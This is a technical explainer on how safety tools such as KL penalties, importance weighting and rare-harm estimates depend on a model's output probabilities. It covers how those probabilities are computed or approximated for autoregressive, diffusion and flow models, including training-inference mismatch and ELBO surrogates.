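# Safety tools that need a model's output probabilities, and what happens when those cannot be computed

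## What is an output probability, and which AI systems can compute one?

A generative model is a program, trained on examples, that produces new text, images, sounds or physical actions. It makes random draws as it works, so the same prompt can lead to different outputs, and each possible output has a definite probability of being produced. The language models behind most chatbots can compute that probability almost exactly for any text. Most image generators, many of the neural networks that control robots, and a newer family of fast text models produce outputs just as readily but cannot compute their probabilities.

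Several safety tools take this probability as an input. Developers who train a model on rewards often penalize it for drifting from an earlier, trusted version, and they compute the drift from the probabilities that both versions assign to the same output. Engineers can estimate how a new robot controller would perform before they switch it on by reweighting the old controller's records, provided they know how likely each controller was to take each recorded action. Estimates of very rare harm, alarms for abnormal inputs and measures of a model's uncertainty also use output probabilities. Anyone who applies these tools to a model whose output probabilities cannot be computed has to approximate them, find a substitute or do without.

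### Definitions, with a three-token example

A *policy* is a model seen as a probability distribution over outputs or actions, given a prompt or situation. The word comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (Nahim, Khan and Ju, 2026) uses $\pi(a \mid s)$ for the probability of action $a$ in situation $s$. With a language model, the prompt is the situation and the whole reply is the action. The *likelihood* of an output is the probability that a policy assigns to it, and the *log-likelihood* is the natural logarithm of that number. Images and motor commands vary continuously, so their likelihood is a probability density, which can be larger than one. The arithmetic below also applies to densities.

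Ordinary language models are *autoregressive*: they produce text in a fixed order, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each position the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the tokens so far. These probabilities multiply to the likelihood of the whole text, an exact identity with which Google DeepMind's *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) opens its account of a model that works differently:

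$$p(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{L} p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

Suppose a user asks about combining two cleaning products and the reply is "Never mix them". The model gives "Never" a probability of 0.5 as the first token, "mix" 0.8 after "Never", and "them" 0.9 after "Never mix". The likelihood of the reply is $0.5 \times 0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.36$, and its log-likelihood is about −1.02. (A real model also has to produce a token that ends the reply, which adds a fourth factor.)

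Suppose that developers train this model further, changing only the probabilities of the first token. The original, which serves as the *reference model*, began with "Never" half the time and "Sure" the other half. The new policy begins with "Never" one time in ten, so its likelihood for "Never mix them" is $0.1 \times 0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.072$. The *importance ratio*, also called the importance weight, is the likelihood of an output under one policy divided by its likelihood under another, here $0.072 / 0.36 = 0.2$. Someone using the old model's replies to estimate the new model's average performance would count this reply at a fifth of its weight. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used training algorithm, computes the same ratio between the current policy and its previous version. As Nahim and colleagues explain, PPO clips the ratio to a narrow band around one, which removes the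 incentive for very large updates.

*KL divergence* turns the comparison of single outputs into a distance between whole policies. It is the average log-ratio of two policies' likelihoods, taken over samples from the first:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{new}} \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi_{\text{new}}}\left[\log \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)}\right]$$

In the example, the log-ratio is $\log 0.2 = -1.61$ for every reply that starts with "Never" and $\log 1.8 = 0.59$ for every reply that starts with "Sure". The new policy starts its reply with "Never" a tenth of the time, so the divergence is $0.1 \times (-1.61) + 0.9 \times 0.59 \approx 0.37$. Inverting the ratio and averaging over the reference model's replies instead gives 0.51, so the order of the two policies matters. Real models have too many possible replies to list, so developers sample some from the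 new policy, compute the likelihood of each under both policies, and average the log-ratios.

### Sampling and scoring

That recipe requires both *sampling*, which means producing an output, and *scoring*, which means computing how probable a given output was. An autoregressive model uses its next-token probabilities for both. It samples by drawing each token from those probabilities, and one can score a given text by feeding it in and reading off the probability of each of its tokens.

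A system can generate outputs without having a practical way to compute their probabilities. For example, a program might draw a random 64-bit number, put it through a complicated scrambling function and use the result to print one sentence from a long list. Running the program takes an instant. But the probability of a particular sentence is the share of all $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ possible starting numbers that lead to it. Unless the scrambling function has some structure that allows a shortcut, the only way to compute that share exactly is to try every number.

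One can estimate an output's likelihood by running such a program many times and counting how often the output appears. For "Never mix them", which has a true likelihood of 0.36, the estimate from a thousand runs would usually be within three percentage points. But likelihoods shrink exponentially with length. A 256-token reply in which every token had a probability of 0.9 has a likelihood of about $2 \times 10^{-12}$, so it would appear about once in 500 billion runs. Counting therefore works for broad categories of output that come up reasonably often, such as replies that contain a refusal, but not for one long text.

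### Why some models can only sample

A *masked diffusion language model* starts from a row of masked positions and fills them in over several steps, in an order that can vary. *DUEL* (Turok, Schiff and colleagues, 2026) writes the model's likelihood as a sum over all the orders in which the text could have appeared, each weighted by how often the sampler would follow it. For example, suppose the text is "Never mix". Filling it in from left to right, the network might give "Never" a probability of 0.5 and then "mix" 0.8, for a product of $0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.40$. From right to left, it might give "mix" 0.3 and then "Never" 0.9, for a product of 0.27. If the sampler fills both positions in one step, neither word can depend on the other, and the result is $0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.15$. A perfectly consistent network would give the same product for both one-at-a-time orders, but trained networks are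 not quite consistent, so one set of weights defines a different policy for each way of choosing positions. A sampler that picks one of the two sequential orders by coin toss has a likelihood of 0.335. A block of 32 tokens has about $2.6 \times 10^{35}$ one-at-a-time orders, and each needs its own run of the network.

One exception is when a fixed rule picks the positions, such as "always fill in the one the network is most confident about". Every order but one then has probability zero, and Turok and colleagues recover the exact likelihood by replaying that order on the given text. This method fails when the sampler picks positions at random or changes tokens it has already placed, as several of the newest models do.

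Continuous diffusion models, the usual kind for images, start with random noise and remove a little of it at each of many steps. Each step is a random draw from a simple distribution with a known formula, so it is easy to compute the *path likelihood*, which is the probability density of the whole sequence of intermediate pictures. But many different sequences could have produced the same final picture, and the likelihood of that picture is the integral of the path likelihood over all of them. For a model that works directly on pixels, a 512-by-512 colour image consists of 786,432 numbers, and each intermediate step adds that many dimensions to the integral.

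*Flow matching* uses randomness only to choose a starting point. The network learns a velocity at every point, and the model follows these velocities from the start to an output, so each start has exactly one path. Computing an output's probability density therefore doesn't require a sum over alternative paths, but it does require tracking how much the flow has stretched or squeezed the space along the way (the change-of-variables formula), which takes a lot of computation. Nahim and colleagues describe much of the work on training flow policies by trial and error as a search for ways to avoid this calculation.

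An *energy-based model* gives every output $x$ a score, the energy $E(x)$. The likelihood of $x$ is $e^{-E(x)}/Z$, where the *normalising constant* $Z$ is the sum of $e^{-E}$ over all possible outputs. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, $Z$ has $10^{15}$ terms even for three-token replies. An autoregressive model avoids this sum because it normalises one position at a time, over 100,000 candidates. Energy-based policies also appear in the theory of the KL penalty. The policy that maximises expected value $Q$ minus $1/\beta$ times the KL divergence from an existing policy $\mu$ is proportional to $\mu(a \mid s)\,e^{\beta Q(s,a)}$, and its normalising constant is usually infeasible to compute. Sampling from such a policy is also hard, but comparing the probabilities of two outputs in the same situation takes little compute because $Z$ cancels, which partly reverses the pattern of diffusion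 models.

### What each safety tool needs

The tools differ in how much of the likelihood they use.

| Safety tool | What its user wants to know | Quantity it needs |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty against a reference model | How far has training moved the policy? | Ratio between two policies, averaged over samples |
| Ratio clipping, as in PPO | Is this update too large? | Ratio between two policies, output by output |
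| Off-policy evaluation by importance weighting | How would a new policy perform, judging by an old one's records? | Ratio between two policies, for each recorded action |
| Estimate of a specific rare, harmful output | How often will it appear? | Likelihood of one output |
| Out-of-distribution detection | Does this input differ in kind from the training data? | Ranking, against the scores of normal inputs |
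| Choice among candidate answers | Which answer does the model favour? | Ranking of outputs |
| Uncertainty measures | How much could the answer have varied? | Spread of the whole distribution |

Ranking outputs is the least demanding use of a probability. A *surrogate likelihood* is any computable stand-in for the true likelihood. If it is too low by the same factor for every output, the order stays right, and a detector with a suitably chosen threshold works as before. The same surrogate would be useless for estimating how often a harmful output will appear.

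Ratios fall in between. An error that is equal for both policies cancels, but further training changes only one policy, and there is no general reason for the errors to stay equal. Small differences also add up over a long text. If the surrogate's log-likelihood error differs between the two policies by 0.05 per token, always in the same direction, the total difference after 256 tokens is 12.8, and the estimated ratio is off by a factor of about 360,000.

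The spread of a distribution is the only quantity in the table that people can sometimes judge from samples alone, by drawing several answers and checking whether they agree. The standard measure of spread, entropy, is the average negative log-likelihood, so computing it still requires scoring.

### Systems without exact likelihoods at the end of 2026

Diffusion language models have become commercial products within about two years, mainly because they are fast. *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues, 2026) describes computing such a model's log-likelihood as "generally intractable" and says that developers instead use the ELBO, a computable quantity that never exceeds the true log-likelihood.

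LLaDA, from China's Ant Group, is the largest of the three open-weight families that Kuleshov and colleagues compare. Bie, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *LLaDA2.1*, presented versions with 16 and 100 billion parameters that can overwrite tokens after placing them. They call the sequence-level log-likelihood intractable and use an ELBO-based estimate in the clipped ratio of their reinforcement learning. At least one tool in the table above therefore already uses a surrogate in a large released model. Ant released LLaDA2.2 on 27 July 2026, according to Yicai's *蚂蚁正式发布LLaDA2.2* (2026). The model card, inclusionAI's *LLaDA2.2-flash*, lists 100 billion parameters, excluding embeddings, and a context of 128,000 tokens, and describes it as a model for agents that use tools over many turns. LLaDA2.2 can also insert and delete tokens while it generates, so the number of positions is no longer fixed.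 Its reinforcement learning also uses the ELBO.

The American company Inception sells Mercury as a service. Inception's *Diffusion at Scale* announced Mercury 3 on 19 October 2026 as more than 40 times larger than Mercury 1, with a speed of 1,068 tokens per second, but gave no parameter count. Inception's *Introducing Mercury 2.5* reports that thousands of developers had used an earlier version, Mercury 2, and that dozens of enterprises had put it into production. The Mercury 3 announcement does not describe how the model chooses or revises positions, so an outsider cannot tell from it whether the fixed-rule exception might apply.

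Google's DiffusionGemma is smaller and explicitly experimental. Its weights were released on 10 June 2026, but *DiffusionGemma* (O'Donoghue and Flennerhag, 2026) still recommends the autoregressive Gemma 4 wherever quality comes first. The model has 25.2 billion parameters and uses about 3.8 billion of them for each token. According to the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report*, generation starts from a canvas of 256 random tokens instead of masks. At each step, the sampler keeps the least uncertain predictions and replaces the rest with new random tokens. This takes up to 48 steps, and about 12 on average. Computing the likelihood would therefore require a sum over every sequence of intermediate canvases rather than over filling-in orders. With a vocabulary of 262,000 tokens, there are roughly $10^{1387}$ possible canvases at each step.

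The same weights can also generate text autoregressively, with slightly lower quality than the original Gemma 4. NVIDIA's Nemotron Diffusion models, which have 3 to 35 billion parameters, have a similar fallback. In the autoregressive mode, the product formula gives a text's exact likelihood, but only under the autoregressive policy. Users who run the fast mode receive samples from a different policy, so a KL penalty or harm estimate computed this way would describe a system they are not using.

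None of this yet affects the most capable language models. Kuleshov and colleagues note that developers have not trained discrete diffusion models with as many parameters, or as much data and computing power, as the leading autoregressive models.

Unlike chatbots, the best current image generators rely mainly on diffusion, according to Lu's (2026) textbook on generative models, which uses Stable Diffusion 3 as a case study. An image generator that produced picture tokens in a fixed order could compute the probability of its outputs as a chatbot does, but diffusion generators have no such order, so they cannot use this method.

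Robotics shows most clearly what people gain when they give up an easily computed likelihood. The traditional policy for continuous control is a Gaussian, a bell curve around one preferred action, and computing an action's likelihood under it takes one line of algebra. But a bell curve has only one peak. Nahim and colleagues point out that when a robot can pass an obstacle on the left or on the right, a Gaussian policy trained on both routes tends to average them and steer for the middle. Diffusion and flow-matching policies can keep the two routes separate. Diffusion policies often need between 5 and 100 network evaluations for one action, which is slow for a robot that has to react in real time, and much of the interest in flow matching comes from the hope that it will need fewer. Neither kind of policy has a simple formula like the Gaussian's for the probability of the action the robot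 has just taken.

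## How exact are the probabilities an ordinary language model reports?

Autoregressive models are the baseline for every approximate likelihood because the product formula gives one number for each text. The formula is exact, but the number a real system computes also depends on its software and sampling settings. If a model reasons before it answers, the formula gives the probability of the reasoning and the answer together, which is often not the probability a safety engineer wants.

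### Two programs, two probabilities for the same token

Developers who train a language model by reinforcement learning usually run two programs on the same weights. An inference engine, such as vLLM or SGLang, generates the replies as fast as possible, and a training engine computes how to adjust the weights. Both implement the same function, yet they assign different probabilities to the same token. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) measures this *training-inference mismatch* as the difference between the two log-probabilities of a sampled token. For example, Qwen3-8B began one solution to a competition problem with "The problem states that there exist real numbers", and the two engines assigned similar probabilities to most of these words. But after "The problem states", the inference engine sampled "that", while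 the training engine gave a probability of 0.56 to a colon and a line break.

The cause is rounding. Most systems store numbers in a 16-bit format called BF16, in which the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. Suppose a program adds 1, 0.003 and 0.003 and rounds after each step. If it starts with the 1, it ends with 1, because 1.003 rounds back down to 1 each time. If it adds the two small terms first, it gets 0.006, and 1.006 rounds up to 1.0078. Real programs usually keep running totals at higher precision, so each discrepancy is smaller, but a large model makes billions of additions per token, and each layer works on the previous layer's rounded output.

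The engines add numbers in different orders because they use different *kernels*, the small programs that carry out an operation such as matrix multiplication on a graphics chip. Even a single engine can give slightly different likelihoods when it scores the same text twice. Servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that the batch size changes how kernels split up a sum. Willison (2025) quotes the company Thinking Machines Lab's finding that varying load, which changes the batch size, is the main reason nearly all language model services are nondeterministic.

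Gaps are much larger in *mixture-of-experts* models, which send each token through only a few of the many subnetworks ("experts") in each layer. A rounding error can change which experts are chosen, so that the two engines run different parts of the network. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training—Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, compared a mixture-of-experts model with a dense one, in which every token passes through the whole network. The two engines chose the same experts in all 24 layers at only 8% of positions. Their log-odds, the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$, differed by more than 1 for 0.028% of sampled tokens in the dense model and 1.13% in the mixture-of-experts model.

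If $p$ is the training engine's probability for a token, $q$ the inference engine's and $\varepsilon$ the difference in log-odds, the ratio between the engines is

$$\frac{p}{q} = p + (1-p)\,e^{\varepsilon}$$

When $\varepsilon = 1$, the ratio is 1.02 for a token with probability 0.99 and 2.7 for a token with probability 0.01. Yu and colleagues found that the typical size of $\varepsilon$ hardly depends on how probable the token is. So the probabilities of improbable tokens are the least reliable in relative terms, and these are the tokens that matter for estimates of rare harm.

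The errors add up over a whole reply. In *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Zhou and Lan (2026) found a numerical gap between the training and inference engines of less than 0.001 nats per token (a nat is one unit of natural logarithm) when the inference engine ran in BF16. The gap was about 0.02 nats per token with a *quantized* inference engine, which saves time and memory by storing weights in 8 bits. On long replies, this larger gap added up to 8.9 nats, so the two engines' likelihoods for the same reply differed by a factor of about 7,000.

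### Mismatch can make training collapse

It was unclear whether mismatch caused training runs to fail or only accompanied the failures, until the zero-mismatch experiments showed that it was a cause for the models they covered. They use a purpose-built inference engine, VeXact, whose log-probabilities match the training engine's bit for bit. Two runs trained the same 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on mathematics and differed only in the inference engine. With vLLM, the model improved until about step 280, then its score on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, the score rose to 0.534. Smaller Qwen and Llama models were also more stable with VeXact.

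The KL divergence can also miss the failure, which is more worrying for safety monitoring. In a second experiment, a small model was trained with GRPO, a relative of PPO that compares several replies to the same prompt. The training engine supplied both probabilities in the ratio between the new and the old policy, which is a common setup. Over the first 650 steps, the reward dropped from 0.87 to about 0.40, while the estimated KL divergence stayed close to that of the healthy run. The estimate compared two versions of the training engine's policy, but the inference engine had written the replies, and users also interact with the inference engine's policy.

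Taking the old probabilities from the inference engine made the divergence visible, but the reward still fell to about 0.4. The updates still followed the training engine's version of the model. In the first ten steps of another run, 17.3% of tokens became more probable when the training signal should have made them less probable, or less probable when it should have made them more so. With VeXact, this didn't happen to any tokens.

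### Which corrections work

The usual correction treats the inference engine as a separate policy. *Truncated importance sampling* multiplies each token's contribution to the update by $p/q$, but caps this ratio at a constant such as 2 or 3 so that a few extreme tokens cannot dominate. Using the product of the ratios over the whole reply removes the bias but makes the estimate very noisy.

*Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues for changing the precision instead. FP16 also uses 16 bits but rounds eight times more finely than BF16 and covers a narrower range of magnitudes. Using FP16 in both engines made the mismatch over whole replies about 24 times smaller. Qi and colleagues then trained a model on 1,460 problems that it could already solve some of the time, so a sound algorithm should get close to 100%. With BF16 and token-level truncation,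 training collapsed after peaking at 82% or 88%, depending on the software. With FP16 and a plain, uncapped ratio, it reached 99%. Running only the inference engine at 32 bits also prevented collapse, but made inference almost three times slower.

Results from 2026 make FP16 look less decisive. In *Beyond Precision*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) report that changing precision did not prevent collapse in their runs, and that token-level truncation was the only importance-sampling correction that did. Qi and colleagues had seen the opposite. Zhang, Li and colleagues also found that the mismatch grows during training and that a tenfold lower learning rate suppresses it. Yu and colleagues compared nine corrections on three mixture-of-experts models. The table gives the average accuracy, in percent, for some of these corrections on five mathematics benchmarks, over three runs each.

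| Correction | Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.0 | 35.8 | 68.3 |
| FP16 in both engines | 31.0 | 36.1 | 68.5 |
| Uncapped token ratio | 32.5 | 35.5 | 68.7 |
| Truncated token ratio | 31.4 | 36.0 | 69.1 |
| Skipping tokens with a ratio outside a fixed range (IcePop) | 34.2 | 36.7 | 69.0 |
| Cap that tightens as the token becomes more probable | 34.8 | 37.2 | 69.9 |

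The last row is Yu and colleagues' own method, which beats the runner-up on all three models by less than one point. FP16 adds at most 0.3 points, probably because the engines can still pick different experts even with finer rounding. *Routing replay* makes them use the same experts by recording the inference engine's choices and reusing them in training. In *Stale but Stable* (2026), adding it to one algorithm raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 32.25% to 34.00%, though this compares single runs on 30 problems.

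Part of the disagreement comes from lumping together different kinds of mismatch. Li and colleagues separate numerical error, which stayed roughly constant over their 40-step runs, from lag, which arises when the inference engine works with outdated weights and grows with every update. One correction, score centering, subtracts the average gradient that one would expect from the inference engine's own distribution. With a quantized engine it matched the 46.5% test accuracy of ordinary training on a small arithmetic task. With outdated weights it managed only 12.2%, and combining it with a truncated ratio gave 32.0%. (The runs were too short to contradict Zhang and colleagues' finding that numerical mismatch grows over hundreds of steps.)

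The best-supported correction that leaves the engines unchanged combines truncating individual tokens with discarding replies that have a large total mismatch. In the VeXact experiments, this combination came closest to the zero-mismatch run. To decide which replies to discard, *CARM* (2026) proposes averaging the absolute values of the log-ratios, because averaging the signed values, as DeepSeek-V3.2 does, lets positive and negative errors cancel.

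Giving both engines the same arithmetic is cleaner where developers can accept the slowdown. *Batch-invariant kernels* add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Using them in only one engine makes that engine's results repeatable, but they may still differ from the other engine's. VeXact uses them in both engines, together with the same model code, and loses some speed.

### Temperature, top-p and outputs with probability zero

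Most systems also adjust the network's probabilities before they draw a token. A *temperature* of $T$ raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to add up to one. *Top-p sampling* keeps the most probable tokens until their total reaches $p$ and drops the rest. *Balancing Diversity and Risk in LLM Sampling* (2024) gives the general form of such truncation: the sampler divides the probabilities of the allowed tokens by their sum and sets all others to zero. Suppose a model has three candidates for the first word of its reply about cleaning products:

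| First token | Network's probability | With temperature 0.5 | With top-p 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| Avoid | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Sure | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0 |

The three columns show three different policies with the same weights. For a product that runs at temperature 0.5, an estimate of harm that uses the network's probability for "Sure" is five times too high. A test that samples with top-p 0.8 will never find the replies that start with "Sure".

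The zero also makes the KL divergence of the full policy from the top-p policy infinite, because the full policy starts with "Sure" a tenth of the time and the ratio is then $0.1/0$. In the other direction, the divergence is $\log(1/0.9) \approx 0.11$. An estimate from samples can miss the infinite divergence. There is a 12% chance that none of 20 samples from the full policy starts with "Sure", and the estimate is then −0.11.

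Failures are harder to notice with importance weighting. Suppose an engineer uses records from the top-p policy to estimate how the full policy would behave. No record starts with "Sure", so the division by zero never occurs, and the weighted average omits a tenth of the full policy's behaviour. The only sign of this is that the weights average 0.9 instead of 1. For an output that is impossible under both policies, the ratio is $0/0$, which is undefined.

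One solution is to turn truncation off while collecting data, as *Stale but Stable* does by setting temperature and top-p to 1. Another is to record which tokens the sampler allowed and apply the same restriction in training, as DeepSeek-V3.2 does, according to jianyuh's *Read on DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025). Very small probabilities also cause problems. According to the same notes, DeepSeek corrected a standard KL estimator whose gradients could grow without bound when the model in training gave a token far less probability than the reference model did.

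It is easy to use the wrong column of the table. According to a reply in the vLLM forum thread *Given a completion text for a fixed prompt text, how to calculate*, vLLM's newer engine computes log-probabilities from the raw output, before temperature and other adjustments. Li and colleagues list reporting probabilities this way as a source of mismatch, along with splitting the text into tokens again. Most sentences can be split in more than one way, so a program that receives only the text may score a different token sequence from the one the model produced. Passing on the token numbers avoids this.

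### The likelihood of an answer after hidden reasoning

A reasoning model writes a chain of thought before its answer, and users may see only the answer. If $x$ is the prompt, $r$ the reasoning and $a$ the answer, then

$$p(a \mid x) = \sum_{r} p(r \mid x)\, p(a \mid x, r)$$

The sum runs over every chain of thought the model could have written. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{5000}$ possible chains of 1,000 tokens. Each term is easy to compute, but there are too many to add up, as with the orders in which a masked diffusion model can fill in tokens.

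Suppose that someone asks whether it is safe to mix bleach and vinegar, and that the model has only three ways of thinking about it:

| Reasoning | Probability of the reasoning | Probability of "No" after it | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acid and bleach release chlorine gas | 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.570 |
| Both are ordinary household cleaners | 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.120 |
| The user seems to have a tested recipe | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.005 |

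The likelihood of "No" is the sum of the products, 0.695. Scoring the answer after a single observed chain of thought gives 0.95, 0.40 or 0.05, depending on the chain. The path likelihood of the first chain together with its answer is 0.57. A path likelihood can never exceed the true value because it is one term of the sum.

For short answers, sampling works reasonably well. One can draw 100 chains of thought, compute the probability of "No" after each and average the results. In the example, the average has a standard error of about 0.03. But sampling fails when an answer depends on rare reasoning. If a harmful answer almost always comes from a chain of thought that the model writes once in a million attempts, 100 samples will almost certainly miss it, and the estimate will be far too low.

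Developers avoid summing over all possible reasoning during training by treating the reasoning and the answer as one long output. The KL divergence between two policies over the whole output is at least as large as the divergence over answers alone, so it cannot understate how much the answers have changed, but it can overstate the change. For example, a model that learns to reason in French but gives the same answers as before would show a large divergence.

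### What outside auditors can compute

Anyone with a model's weights can do all of these calculations. An auditor who works through a commercial interface depends on what it returns.

| The interface returns | What the auditor can estimate | What remains out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | How often common behaviours occur; whether repeated answers agree | The likelihood of any particular long reply |
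| Log-probabilities of the tokens it generates | Also the likelihood of the model's own replies, and its entropy | The likelihood of a reply that the auditor wrote or took from another model |
| Log-probabilities of any text the auditor submits | Also importance ratios, and the KL divergence between two versions | The exact likelihood of an answer after hidden reasoning |

An auditor cannot measure how far an update has moved a model if the interface reports probabilities only for its own output, because the measurement requires the old version's probabilities for the new version's replies. Some interfaces might list a few runner-up tokens at each position. This helps with short answers such as "yes" or "no", but the list omits improbable tokens. Li and colleagues face a similar gap in training, where their inference engine reports only the 128 most probable tokens. They fill in the rest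 from the training engine's probabilities, but an outsider has no second engine to use.

Auditors also need to know whether the reported probabilities were computed before or after temperature and truncation were applied, and whether a hidden chain of thought preceded the answer. In the bleach example, an interface that hides the reasoning but reports the answer's probability might return 0.95 on one request and 0.05 on the next. The auditor could estimate how common each kind of reasoning is only by asking many times.

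## How closely can a diffusion language model's likelihood be approximated?

Most masked diffusion samplers can fill in a text in far too many orders to sum the probabilities over all of them, so researchers use surrogate likelihoods. The surrogates that use the least compute take a single run of the network (a *pass*) and can be off by several nats per token. Those that use the most take one pass per generation step and give the exact value for some samplers.

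### The ELBO as an average over orders

Suppose that a model fills in one position at a time and picks each position uniformly at random. Let $\sigma$ be an order and $p(x \mid \sigma)$ the product of the token probabilities along it. The likelihood of a text with $L$ tokens is the average of this product over all $L!$ orders. The ELBO averages the logarithms instead:

$$\mathrm{ELBO}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\sigma}\left[\log p(x \mid \sigma)\right] \;\le\; \log \mathbb{E}_{\sigma}\left[p(x \mid \sigma)\right] = \log p(x)$$

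Jensen's inequality holds here because the logarithm drops steeply near zero, so an order that gives the text a low probability lowers the average of the logarithms more than it lowers the logarithm of the average. Turok and colleagues prove that the two sides are equal only if every order gives the text the same probability.

The ELBO is much easier to estimate than the likelihood because the estimate doesn't require following an order to its end. When $m$ positions are still masked, a random order is equally likely to pick any of them next, so the expected contribution of this step is the average log-probability of the $m$ masked tokens. One pass over the partly masked text gives all $m$ values. An engineer can therefore draw $m$ uniformly at random between 1 and $L$, mask $m$ random positions, run the network once, add up the log-probabilities of the masked tokens and multiply the sum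 by $L/m$. The average of many such estimates approaches the ELBO. Developers also train masked diffusion models by maximizing the ELBO.

For example, a network might give a two-word text a probability of 0.4 from left to right but only 0.1 from right to left. The average of $\log 0.4$ and $\log 0.1$ is $\log 0.2$. A sampler that picks the order by coin toss gives the text a likelihood of 0.25, and one that always goes from left to right gives it 0.4. The table compares this model with another that gives the text a probability of 0.25 in either direction.

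| | Model A | Model B | Ratio A/B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability from left to right | 0.4 | 0.25 | 1.6 |
| Probability from right to left | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.4 |
| Likelihood with a random order | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| ELBO, converted to a probability | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.8 |

The importance ratio computed from the two ELBOs is 0.8. The true ratio is 1 if both models generate tokens in random order, and 1.6 if both generate them from left to right. In the left-to-right case, the estimate is below 1 although the true ratio is above 1.

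### Errors in ratios

The example shows a general problem with ratios. If $g$ is the gap between a policy's true log-likelihood and its ELBO, then

$$\log \frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)} = \mathrm{ELBO}_{\text{new}}(x) - \mathrm{ELBO}_{\text{ref}}(x) + \left(g_{\text{new}} - g_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

Both gaps are at least zero, but their difference can have either sign, so subtracting one lower bound from the other does not bound the log-ratio in either direction. *Generative Frontiers* (Pynadath, Shi and Zhang, 2026) makes the related point that comparing models by their ELBOs is unreliable when the models are built differently, because the gap depends on how each model is built. A policy and its reference model usually have the same architecture, but this does not remove the problem, since models A and B above also share an architecture. A lower bound on the log-ratio requires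 a lower bound on the new policy's log-likelihood and an upper bound on the reference model's.

The same problem affects attempts to make bad outputs less likely. Raising the ELBO of a good reply raises a lower bound on its likelihood. But *SPG* (Wang, Rashidinejad and colleagues, 2025) points out that lowering the ELBO of a bad reply doesn't guarantee that the reply becomes less likely. Suppose that training changes model A's two probabilities from 0.4 and 0.1 to 0.5 and 0.02. The ELBO falls from 0.2 to 0.1, but the likelihood under a random order rises from 0.25 to 0.26.

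Noise causes another error. An ELBO estimate from a few random masks is too high about as often as it is too low, so the errors average out as long as one works with logarithms. But an importance ratio is the exponential of a difference in log-likelihoods. If $\varepsilon$ is normal noise with mean zero and standard deviation $s$, then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[e^{\varepsilon}\right] = e^{s^2/2}$$

If the noise in one log-likelihood estimate has a standard deviation of 2, the estimated ratio is too large by a factor of $e^2 \approx 7.4$ on average. Half of the individual estimates are too low, but about one in forty is more than fifty times too high, and these few dominate the average. If both log-likelihoods have independent noise of this size, the factor is $e^4 \approx 55$. Using the same random masks for both policies cancels some of the noise. Averaging also reduces it. With 16 draws per estimate,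 the standard deviation falls from 2 to 0.5 and the factor from 7.4 to 1.13. However, averaging does not remove the gap between the ELBO and the log-likelihood, no matter how many draws are used.

### Estimates from one pass or a few

Masking the whole reply and running the network once gives every token's probability given only the prompt. The product of these probabilities is the *mean-field* estimate. An early method for training diffusion language models on rewards, d1, uses the individual token probabilities in its importance ratios. Zhao, Liang and colleagues (2025) explain in *DiFFPO* that the estimate is flawed because the network also conditions on the tokens it has already placed during generation. The estimate is exact for the first token to appear, because the network has only the prompt at that point. Averaged over 100 prompts per dataset, the KL divergence between the true and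 mean-field predictions then grew with every step.

The mean-field estimate of log-likelihood is too low on average over replies sampled from the policy. The average shortfall is the KL divergence of the policy from a distribution that draws every token independently, and KL divergence is never negative. For an individual reply, the estimate can be too high or too low.

Ivanov, Kholkin and colleagues (2026), in *TUBE*, provide figures that show how large it can be. They report *perplexity*, the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood per token, so lower is better and a perplexity of 20 corresponds to a typical token probability of 1/20. Their model writes blocks of four tokens from left to right and varies the order only within each block. When it fills in a block one token at a time in random order, its perplexity on web text is 18.46. Scoring all four tokens of a block in one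 pass gives 97.78, a difference of 1.67 nats per token, even though each token is missing at most three neighbours. For a similar model with blocks of 16, the one-pass figure is 398.63, and the true value for one-at-a-time filling is at most about 19.3. (The one-pass figures are exact for a sampler that fills each block in a single step. They are wrong only as estimates for slower samplers.)

Extra passes through the network improve the estimate. Zhao and colleagues pick one random intermediate state from the generation process and include it in the network's input when scoring all later tokens. They prove that this is at least as accurate as the mean-field estimate on average, assuming that later states are always more informative than earlier ones. Wang, Turok and colleagues (2026), in *d2*, divide a recorded generation into $N$ equal segments and use one pass for each. With $N = 1$ this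 is the mean-field estimate, and with one segment per step it is exact for the recorded path. On four test sets, the error for LLaDA-8B-Instruct, an early LLaDA model with 8 billion parameters, fell steadily as $N$ grew.

Their theorem about this error guarantees much less accuracy than the measurements show. It bounds the total divergence by $L \log(T/N + 1)$ plus a term for how much predictions change within a segment. For $L = 256$ tokens, $T = 128$ steps and $N = 16$ segments, the first term alone is 562 nats. It is still 177 nats when every step has its own segment and the real error is zero. The theorem supports using more segments, but its bound is too loose to be a useful error bar.

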